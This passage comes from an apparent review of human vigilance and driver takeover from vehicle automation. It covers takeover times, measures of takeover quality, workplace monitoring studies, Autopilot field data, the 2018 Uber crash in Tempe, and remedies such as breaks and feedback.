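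Factors that lengthen the average takeover time may delay the slowest drivers more than the average driver. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time. If a handheld device lengthened every driver's time by 26 per cent, the mean in the example would rise by 0.8 seconds and the 99th percentile by 2.1 seconds.

Leaving out late responses can make the average takeover time misleadingly short. With the same distribution, if an experiment had a time budget of three seconds and counted only the drivers who responded within it, the average would be 2.1 seconds instead of 3.0, even though nobody reacted faster. This could explain some of the apparent effect of short time budgets.

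Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget. Crashes may come from extremely rare delays, such as when a driver has fallen asleep, and a curve fitted to the takeover times of people who were awake would not predict how often such delays occur.

### How much time to allow

The experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate led their researchers to suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. A common choice is seven seconds, but some researchers consider it too short for a distracted driver. Liang and colleagues divide the budget into two parts:

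time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has left to complete the manoeuvre after taking over. One analysis of ten experiments found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, and concluded that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This is a rough guide at most. The experiments used different standards for a good takeover, and several tested only two time budgets. One experiment had a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average would be 5.3 seconds. The calculation also uses average or typical takeover times, so a slow driver would have a much smaller buffer than the average.

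Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and adjust the time budget accordingly. As a hypothesis for future experiments, they suggest that takeover performance improves as the budget grows and then worsens slightly, because a driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm. An adaptive budget would work only for limits that the car can foresee, such as a motorway exit. To give 15 seconds' notice of an obstacle at 130 kilometres per hour, the car would have to detect it more than 500 metres away.

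### After a long automated drive

Zhang and colleagues did not code how drowsy drivers were or how long the car had been driving itself, because many studies did not report this information. Their synthesis therefore cannot show whether people take over more slowly once their vigilance has fallen. Some experiments leave no time for vigilance to fall. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes one in which each person took over nine times, always within a minute of the automation starting.

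Jarosch and colleagues review two experiments with longer drives. In each, some people did a lively quiz and others a monotonous monitoring task. After 25 minutes, the two groups took over equally fast. After 50 minutes, the monotonous group looked at the road 0.33 seconds later and braked 0.62 seconds later (2.33 seconds compared with 1.71). Four people in that group hit the obstacle, compared with two in the quiz group, a difference that could easily be chance. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 22 metres in 0.62 seconds. This braking delay is less than half the average delay from using a handheld device, though a bored driver may also be using one.

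Other experiments varied the length of the drive. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, 30 people in a moving simulator watched a film of their choice while the car drove for ten minutes, then an hour, then ten minutes again. They took over more slowly and less well after the hour-long drive. Placing the long drive between two short ones was a sensible precaution, since practice alone would have improved each successive takeover.

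*Getting back in the loop* divided 52 people into four groups, whose cars drove themselves for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes before a request to take over within 8.3 seconds. It did not find that takeovers got steadily worse the longer the car had driven itself. The 15-minute group appeared safest overall, and performance changed markedly when people repeated the drive. With about 13 people in each group, a few unusually quick or slow drivers could have produced this pattern.

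Results from a real car were more reassuring. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people follow another vehicle on a test track and take over before a zone of road works, once after a short automated drive and once after a long one. All took over well before reaching the zone. However, the request came early, so a half-second delay would have made little difference. In all of these experiments, the car signalled the driver to take over, so none tested how a long drive affects responses to silent failures.

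## Takeover quality and situation awareness

Drivers can take hold of the steering wheel before they understand the traffic around them. Gold and Bengler found that drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.5 to 1.8 seconds after a takeover request, less than a second after they first looked at the road. That is hardly enough time to learn what is ahead, let alone what is behind. The review by Liang and colleagues cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely varied between scenarios, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex. A driver may therefore grab the wheel as quickly in dense traffic as on an empty road, although dense traffic takes longer to understand.

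Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person controls the vehicle after intervening. A driver who reacts promptly but then swerves into another car has still failed the last step that the catch probability covers.

### Measuring a good takeover

Time to collision is the time left before the car hits an obstacle if neither changes speed:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle / closing speed

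A car 60 metres from a stationary lorry and travelling at 20 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. Researchers usually report the lowest value between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre, and a higher minimum means a safer takeover.

Peak acceleration measures how violently the driver brakes or swerves. Tyres have a limited grip, which braking and turning share, so researchers can combine the two:

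total acceleration = √(braking² + sideways acceleration²)

A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while turning with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² has a total acceleration of 6.4 m/s². The car becomes unstable as the total approaches the limit of the tyres, roughly 10 m/s² on a dry road.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting the obstacle | Danger to traffic alongside or behind |
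| Peak acceleration | How abruptly the driver braked or steered | A driver who does nothing |
| Lane deviation | How much the car wandered in its lane | The difference between wandering and a deliberate lane change |
| Mirror and shoulder checks | Whether the driver looked for other traffic | Whether the driver understood what was there |
| Collisions | Outright failures | Near misses |

These measures can rank the same drivers differently. A driver who brakes hard at once keeps a long time to collision but has a high peak acceleration, while one who steers gently past the obstacle at the last moment has a short time to collision and a low peak acceleration. The measures are also specific to road vehicles, so a study of control-room operators would need others, such as how far a pressure deviates from its normal range.

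Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021), reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers, all of which reported at least one measure of quality. The most common, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, appeared in only 19. Minimum time to collision appeared in 17, and collision counts in seven. Anyone who wants to combine results must therefore either use the few studies that share a measure or combine different measures.

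Studies that use the same name for a measure may calculate it differently. Cao and colleagues found that researchers ended the takeover time at different steering wheel angles, ranging from 0.25 to 10 degrees. For a driver who turns the wheel steadily at 10 degrees a second, those two extremes give times almost a second apart. Definitions of time to collision and lane deviation also varied. A study that measures lane deviation during a lane change will find much larger values than one that measures it afterwards, even if the drivers steer equally well.

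### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how the time budget affects the speed and quality of a takeover. BMW employees sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at up to 120 kilometres per hour along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road, and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in their lane, while the middle lane was free. At the same moment, the car issued a takeover request, with half the drivers five seconds from the crash and the other half seven.

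The analysis included 15 drivers with the shorter budget and 13 with the longer one. Another 13 people drove the same route by hand and got no warning sound.

| Measure | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

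Drivers with seven seconds to take over used about half of the two extra seconds before braking and had the rest for the manoeuvre. Drivers with five seconds braked more often and made fewer mirror and shoulder checks. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time decide and react faster but generally perform worse.

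The evidence for worse performance is weaker than the evidence for faster reactions. The difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets was not statistically significant, and an experiment would need about 160 drivers in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Only a minority of drivers in each group, including the group given seven seconds, looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

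The comparison with manual driving suggests that starting late is only part of the problem. Manual drivers who were five seconds from the crash when it came into view intervened after about 1.2 seconds, which left them about 3.8 seconds. Drivers with the seven-second budget who braked did so with 3.9 seconds left, yet the average peak acceleration in their group was about twice as high. Manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel and probably knew more about the surrounding traffic. However, the manual group had only five people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

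### How long steering takes to settle

Drivers may steer unsteadily for some time after taking over, even with no obstacle in the way. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers then had to steer by hand for at least a minute, and the researchers examined their steering, lane position and gaze in five-second blocks.

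In both drives, people took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's lane position. At 70 miles per hour, the car covers more than a kilometre in that time. From about ten seconds after the switch-off, drivers kept a steadier course if the automation had switched off on the fixed schedule. Their gaze was steadier too. After the unscheduled switch-off, they looked at the centre of the road much more at 15 to 20 seconds, then gradually less until about 40 to 45 seconds.

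Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. But when the switch-off was unscheduled, the drivers had also just been looking away from the road, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of surprise and distraction. Drivers whose lane position stays unsettled for 40 seconds may still be able to avoid a crash during that time. In Gold's study, drivers went around an obstacle within seven seconds, though often roughly.

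Planned handovers, such as those before a motorway exit, can allow for this settling time. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) notes that researchers had concentrated on emergencies, although planned handovers are probably more common. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over than drivers under pressure, depending on what else they were doing. If drivers use the extra time to look around, a longer takeover time could accompany a better takeover.

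The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment, described earlier, took 25.7 seconds to resume control. If that driver then needed 40 seconds to settle, a car travelling at 70 miles per hour would have to request the takeover about two kilometres before the exit.

### Rebuilding situation awareness

A driver who looks up has to rebuild situation awareness, and a single glance shows what is there better than what will happen next. Suppose a car is 50 metres behind in the next lane and approaching 30 kilometres per hour faster. A driver who glances in the mirror for half a second can see the car, but in that time the gap shrinks by only about four metres and the car's image grows by only 9 per cent. After three seconds the gap has halved and the image has doubled, and after six seconds the car is alongside. A driver who changes lanes after one glance may therefore not know how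 soon the other car will arrive.

Experimenters can study this process by showing people a traffic scene for different lengths of time, then hiding it and asking where the other vehicles were and how fast they were moving. They can also vary how early the takeover request comes. In a simulator study of a Level 3 car, Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) found that drivers had better situation awareness when they had more time to take over. In a web-based study, Tan and Zhang (2022) tested the effect of warning time before a motorway exit and found that people with better situation awareness more often managed a safe manoeuvre. A web-based study can measure what people notice and decide, but not how well they would steer.

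Knowing more about the traffic does not always make a takeover smoother. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) compared situation awareness with spare capacity, the amount by which a driver's ability exceeds the task's demands. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway, seven seconds before a collision. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. They measured situation awareness and spare capacity with eye-tracking and with questionnaires after each takeover, and analysed 466 takeovers.

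The researchers first trained a statistical model to predict each driver's performance from characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. They then added situation awareness or spare capacity to the model and recorded how much the prediction error fell.

| What the model predicted | Fall in error with situation awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
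| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Peak deceleration | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3.0% (not significant) |

Situation awareness was thus more useful for predicting quick reactions, and spare capacity was more useful for predicting smooth control. Neither significantly improved the prediction of how close drivers came to a collision. The improvements were modest, and the direction of cause is unclear because drivers rated their own capability after the takeover. Someone who had just braked hard may have given a low rating for that reason.

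Mirror checks may also be an unreliable measure of takeover quality. Gold and colleagues treated them as a sign of a careful lane change, but in the 2025 experiment, drivers who spent more time looking at the side mirrors tended to steer and brake more abruptly. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of low spare capacity. Drivers who looked at the mirrors briefly were more satisfied with their performance. A long look in the mirror may mean that a driver is being careful, struggling to understand the traffic, or both, so counting glances cannot establish how well the driver is coping.

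### When the hazard matters more than the task

The hazard a driver faces after taking over can affect the manoeuvre more than what they were doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 people took over from a simulated car in six situations. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed vehicle blocking the left lane. Before each hazard, drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did an auditory memory task.

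The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. When drivers had no other task, this took about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. Drivers also braked harder on average for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more. Azimi and colleagues suggest that drivers had to keep watching the moving person and adjusting their plan, whereas they could immediately choose a way round the stationary vehicle.

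A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver should slow down and wait if a pedestrian might move again. Practice may also explain part of the difference. The paper labels the pedestrian the first event and the crash the second, and if drivers met them in that order, they had more experience when they reached the crash.

Neither conversation nor the memory task significantly affected the length of the manoeuvre. Conversation shortened it by an average of about 0.4 seconds for the pedestrian and 0.9 seconds for the crashed vehicle, and the memory task changed it by less than half a second for either hazard. For the pedestrian, an effect of about two seconds in either direction remains possible. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free, so the result may not apply to reading or holding a telephone. Drivers rated their mental demand and effort as lower with the memory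 task than with no task. The researchers suggest that passive monitoring may be demanding, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road.

### One takeover from request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour while its driver uses a tablet, and it issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The table combines averages from different experiments and shows how far the car would travel at that speed.

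| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | The driver first looks at the road | 30 m |
| 1.8 s | The hands touch the wheel | 60 m |
| 3.1 s | The driver first brakes deliberately | 103 m |
| 7 s | The car reaches the obstacle if the driver has done nothing | 233 m |
| 35–40 s | The car holds a steady position in its lane | 1.2–1.3 km |

Eye-trackers can time the first glance precisely, but only six of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed reported when drivers first fixated on the road. The first deliberate input is the best-studied point, although its timing depends on the driver's task, the time budget and the threshold researchers use to count an input as deliberate. Situation awareness has no row in the table because it builds up gradually, and a driver may know enough to brake before knowing enough to change lanes. The time to stable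 control is the least certain figure because it comes from a single experiment in which drivers had no obstacle to avoid. Steadying the car after an emergency swerve could take longer.

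## Evidence from roads and workplaces

The decline in detections that researchers find in the laboratory may result partly from how they run their experiments. Volunteers have little reason to care whether they miss a double jump of a clock hand. They are often students, someone else chose the task, and they know that a mistake will hurt nobody. People who monitor systems at work are trained and paid, and may know that a missed signal could kill someone.

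### A product of the method?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. Hancock argues that people who are made to keep watching adjust sensibly to bad circumstances, and that researchers have mistaken this adjustment for a loss of capacity. He therefore holds designers responsible for the missed signals and wants them to build systems that don't require people to keep watching.

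An employer who needs a human backup can take little reassurance from Hancock's argument about the cause of the decline. A company imposes the watch on its safety driver, as an experimenter does on a participant. If people adjust to an imposed watch by detecting less, they will do so in a car as well as in a laboratory.

Other critics doubt that laboratory tasks resemble real ones. In *Vigilance*, a review of research relevant to guards at nuclear sites, See (2014) accepts that experimenters long imitated the faint, brief blips of wartime radar, usually on a plain background and from a single source. People who keep watch today often scan cluttered, moving scenes for several kinds of target. But See replies that studies with more realistic displays have so far found no significant departure from the older results.

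She also lists failures by professionals. In 2012, for example, three protesters broke into a uranium storage site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and guards did not detect them for more than two hours, even though the protesters had set off alarms. Such cases show that trained people can miss important signals, but not how often they do or whether misses become more likely as a watch goes on, because nobody lists the intruders that guards caught.

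Measurements from real work are scarce. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four that had looked for it in real work. The oldest is a Royal Air Force report from 1944, which found a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. The report is brief, gives little detail about its methods and does not state the number of operators. Researchers still find studies of real work difficult, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance on conducting them.

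### Reading mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues ran by far the largest test, analysing the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in the English breast screening programme. The software recorded when an expert entered each decision, so the researchers could count how many women's mammograms the expert had read since their last pause of at least 20 minutes. To identify which women had cancer, the researchers used biopsy results and cancers that came to light within three years.

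Cancer detection did not change significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which most experts took more than two hours to read. The experts became faster, however, and recalled fewer women for further tests.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Most recalled women do not have cancer, so the experts were raising fewer false alarms. Easier cases towards the end do not explain the change, because in one arm of the original trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so it did not arise because quick, confident experts worked longer.

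The experts' sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, but their response criterion rose, meaning that they became more cautious, as many laboratory studies have found. Here, the added caution seems to have reduced detections only slightly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts begin by recalling many women with only minimal signs of cancer, so a stricter criterion mostly removes false alarms.

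A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found that, over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers detected per thousand women fell by 0.2, or about 5 per cent, while false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The researchers had no data on missed cancers, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the English data, each five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. At that rate, the odds fall by about 4 per cent over 100 cases, which is close to the Norwegian figure, and by about 8 per cent over 200 cases (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of 3 per cent). The English study therefore rules out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline.

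Even a modest decline would be milder than many found in the laboratory, perhaps because of the nature of the work. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has decided, and the expert chooses when to rest. An expert whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still examine the image afterwards, whereas a safety driver may miss the only chance to act. Reading mammograms is also active work that requires a decision every minute or so. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their findings to apply mainly to other medical images that people examine at their own pace.

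### Airport screeners

Airport screeners have less control over their pace. They search X-ray images of bags, and airports measure their hit rate by inserting artificial threats into some images. In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez analysed such records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. Screeners who handled few bags kept a stable hit rate. Among those who handled more than 5.4 a minute, the hit rate fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30, so the share of threats missed more than doubled.

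*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of longer screening sessions at an international airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. One group of 22 could screen for up to an hour, and a control group of 19 kept to the usual limit of about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to judge each bag.

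In the group with longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners sped up and detected fewer threats as the session went on. Buser and colleagues explain this with a theory close to Hancock's, in which people change how they work to save effort before they run out of it. In an earlier laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners also detected fewer threats and decided faster after the first hour, and they raised fewer false alarms.

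The airport study probably understates how much performance would fall if screeners had to work for a full hour. Screeners in the study could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. Those still working after 50 minutes may have been the ones who felt least tired that day.

In a much larger data set, the effect of time was small. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 artificial threats shown to 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. The hit rate fell during a session, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to judge. But an increase of one standard deviation in time at the screen lowered the log-odds of a hit by only 0.025, which is a loss of about 0.2 percentage points for a screener who detects 90 per cent of threats.

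With so many observations, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Differences between screeners were much larger, which suggests that an employer could gain more from selection or training than from shortening such sessions further. However, the analysis excluded sessions of more than 25 minutes, so it could not detect a decline that begins later. Without data on false alarms, it also could not distinguish caution from a loss of sensitivity.

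The same screeners worked sometimes beside the conveyor belt, among noise and impatient passengers, and sometimes in a remote room. They detected slightly more threats in the remote room, a gain of about 0.9 percentage points for a screener who otherwise detected 90 per cent. Latscha and colleagues had expected this because the room has fewer distractions. The result shows that distance alone does not necessarily make people worse at monitoring, but it is weak evidence about the remote supervision of vehicles. An X-ray image is the same wherever a screener views it, whereas a remote supervisor sees only what the cameras capture, after a delay.

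### Watches with less to do

Air-defence operators are closer to passive monitors. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues added simulated aircraft tracks that looked exactly like real ones to the live display that operators used to identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Across 16 operators, detection did not decline significantly with time on watch, but it did decline on the shift from midnight to seven in the morning.

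See considers this result entirely consistent with laboratory studies, but Mackworth's participants got worse without working a night shift. The result fits better with the idea that experienced people can stay vigilant when rested but not when sleepy. The late hour may also explain part of the night-time decline, and 16 operators are too few to rule out a small decline during the day.

Security staff who watch camera footage appear to struggle more. In a 2011 study by Donald and Donald, 42 working operators watched 90 minutes of real video from diamond-processing plants, looking for behaviour such as picking up a small object. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. They repeatedly disengaged and re-engaged, which resembles the lapses that McCarley and others inferred from psychometric curves. However, the operators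 knew they were in a study and were not trying to catch an actual thief.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) had 30 ships' officers stand watch in a bridge simulator for eight days, alternating four hours on duty with eight hours off. On a separate vigilance test, the officers were slower and had more lapses at the end of each watch than at the beginning. This is good evidence that their alertness fell during each watch, but it does not establish that they would have missed another ship, since ships move slowly and stay visible for many minutes.

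Studies of inspectors are also divided. Hartley and colleagues (1989) found that people searching for noxious weeds from the air got significantly worse over several hours. Spencer and Schurman (1995) found no change over four hours among inspectors who used electrical probes to look for flaws and worked at their own pace. Like people reading mammograms, the inspectors with probes could take their time over each signal, while the aerial searchers could see a weed only as they flew over it.

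### Drivers on public roads

Drivers also have to respond quickly to hazards, and private drivers receive no training as monitors. The best-known evidence that they monitor automation well comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues analysed recordings from 21 cars that their owners used for ordinary trips. Sixteen cars had first-generation Autopilot hardware and five had second-generation hardware. The cars covered about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on, roughly a third of all the miles recorded.

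Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions when the driver ended automated driving, and classified some as responses to a "tricky situation" that could have become dangerous. Drivers met such a situation about once every 9.2 miles. The researchers concluded that drivers remained functionally vigilant, meaning that they responded to these challenges well enough, and did not trust the system so much that they supervised it less well.

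The study's sample is biased toward drivers who noticed the problem, because it started from the moments when drivers took over. A fault that a driver overlooked and that caused no harm would not be in the sample, because the driver would not have switched the system off. The participants were also early owners of a new technology and may have been unusually interested in its limits.

Drivers in the MIT study had to deal with a tricky situation about every 9.2 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is about every nine minutes, which leaves little time to become complacent. Newer systems may need help much less often. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* quotes Guy Mangiamele, whose company evaluates car technology, as saying that it may take 500 or 1,000 miles before Tesla's current system gets something wrong. If this informed guess is roughly right, drivers in the study had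 to deal with problems far more often than today's owners do, and today's owners can't be assumed to be as vigilant.

In 2021 Morando and colleagues, also at MIT, used recordings to study where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on 290 occasions. Drivers spent less time looking at the road ahead before they took over than afterwards, and did not make up for it with longer looks ahead. This need not contradict Fridman's conclusion, since people can look away more often and still look back in time, but it left them a smaller margin if something happened suddenly.

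Habits can also change with experience. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT followed 20 volunteers for four weeks. Half drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. With about ten drivers, the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with automation complacency.

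A driver may also be wrong about whether the automation is on. According to Carscoops, the American football coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Tesla's driver assistance for years, bent down to pick up his phone, assuming that the system was engaged. It was not, and his car drifted into oncoming traffic. No automation failed in this crash, so an experiment that counts missed failures would not detect this kind of error.

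### What crash rates can establish

In studies of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus published in 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in everyday use. This is not evidence that partial automation causes crashes, as one might expect it to if drivers were poor backups.

A crash rate combines the quality of the automation with the quality of the monitor. If every missed failure led to a crash, then:

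crashes per mile = failures per mile × (1 − catch probability)

A car that fails every 10 miles, with a driver who catches 99.99 per cent of failures, would crash once in 100,000 miles. A car that fails every 1,000 miles would have the same crash rate with a driver who catches 99 per cent, even though that driver is a hundred times more likely to miss a given failure. Researchers also have to allow for road type, because people use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

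The formula rules out some extreme views. In the invented example, where each of three steps succeeds nine times in ten, drivers miss 27 per cent of tricky situations. If drivers in the MIT study had missed that share, and each miss had caused a crash, they would have crashed about every 34 miles. Real drivers crash far less often, so they must catch nearly all such situations, or most of the situations must be harmless when missed, or both.

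Crash investigations have the opposite bias to the MIT study because they start with cases in which the human backup failed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing several hundred crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Five seconds is longer than the average takeover time in most experiments, so slowness in taking the controls cannot explain these crashes. The drivers probably were not looking, or expected the car to respond. The investigation does not show how many other drivers faced the same hazards and braked.

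Opinion surveys add little to this evidence. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misuse or misunderstanding of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo financed the survey, which recorded specialists' beliefs, not crashes.

### The crash in Tempe

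The most thoroughly documented failure of a professional monitor on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

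The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the safety driver to do so. The car sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for the safety driver to react, so the failure was in effect silent.

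During the trip, the safety driver had repeatedly looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and back at the road only about one second before it. She took hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

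In terms of the catch probability, the driver failed at the first step, noticing. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It said the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, and found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one in the passenger seat to record what the system did. In late 2017, a few months before the crash, it switched to a single operator. A second person would probably have objected to the operator watching a television programme, and might also have seen Herzberg. The NTSB found that removing the second person had worsened the effects of the company's weak supervision.

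The crash does not show how often safety drivers stop watching. Uber could have found out for its own fleet, because cameras in its cars filmed the drivers, but according to the NTSB, managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

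## Breaks, feedback and attention monitoring

Uber could have guarded against an inattentive safety driver by keeping the second operator or by reviewing its recordings of drivers. Employers can also give monitors breaks, tell them how well they are doing, insert artificial signals or give them more to do. These remedies address different causes of missed signals. For example, someone who has become too cautious about reporting signals needs a reason to report more, which a break may not provide.

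### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's watchers recovered fully when they rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches. That schedule would require two people for every display, so later researchers tried shorter breaks.

Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, report 14 experiments for the US Army with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees sat in soundproof booths, each facing a circle of 20 red lamps that lit one after another, 240 a minute. They had to press a button when a lamp failed to light. In one experiment, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without a break, while another 20 left the booth for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours. Detection stayed almost constant in the group with breaks, but in the other group it dropped and remained low. The result was the same whether lamps failed to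 light 6 or 24 times an hour.

Four people can keep three displays covered if each takes ten minutes off after every half-hour. Shorter breaks may also be enough. In Jenkins's 1958 experiment with a clocklike device and a flashing light, some people were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement*, this greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. McCormack interrupted people once, after 40 minutes, and found that their response times improved more when the interruption was longer.

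People probably need a break sooner when they are busier. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, cites a study, probably the one by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. A break every half-hour would come too late for these screeners.

People also need to know when a break will end. Helton and Russell note that rest does not always restore performance, and suggest that someone who might have to resume at any moment is in effect still keeping watch. Participants in their experiments recovered well, and they could see how much of the break was left. A remote operator who spends a break beside the display, ready to help, may therefore gain little from it.

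A lone safety driver cannot stop watching for even 30 seconds unless the car is parked. A second driver could take over, but whoever starts a shift has to learn what the traffic and the automation are doing. Very short shifts would mean many such handovers, and none of these experiments measured how often people miss a signal during a handover.

### Messages, feedback and supervision

Shalev reports that waiting for a telephone message made Mackworth's participants perform worse overall, but that they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. According to the Dalhousie review, however, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

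The two findings are compatible if the call helped because it interrupted the watch, regardless of what the caller said. The review puts the call in the same category as the half-hour break, whereas Shalev describes the message as motivating. A neutral call, such as a wrong number, would have helped to show whether the interruption or the message made the difference. Until someone makes that comparison, employers have little reason to expect posters or speeches about staying alert to help much.

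Mackworth had more success with feedback, or knowledge of results. Telling people how they were performing reduced or eliminated the decrement. People usually do not know when they have missed a signal, so they cannot tell that they have become too cautious. Feedback corrects this and also breaks the monotony.

Later results are mixed. Bergum and Lehr had 60 trainees watch for signals for an hour. One group saw a green light after each detection and a red light after each miss, another got this feedback for half the signals, and a third got none. Groups with more feedback detected more signals, but the differences were not statistically significant, and detections declined overall. Each trainee had only about four signals per 20-minute period, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When all three groups then watched for 90 minutes without feedback, they performed about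 equally well. The experiments by Robison and colleagues also gave conflicting results, perhaps because feedback helps people with lower reasoning scores most.

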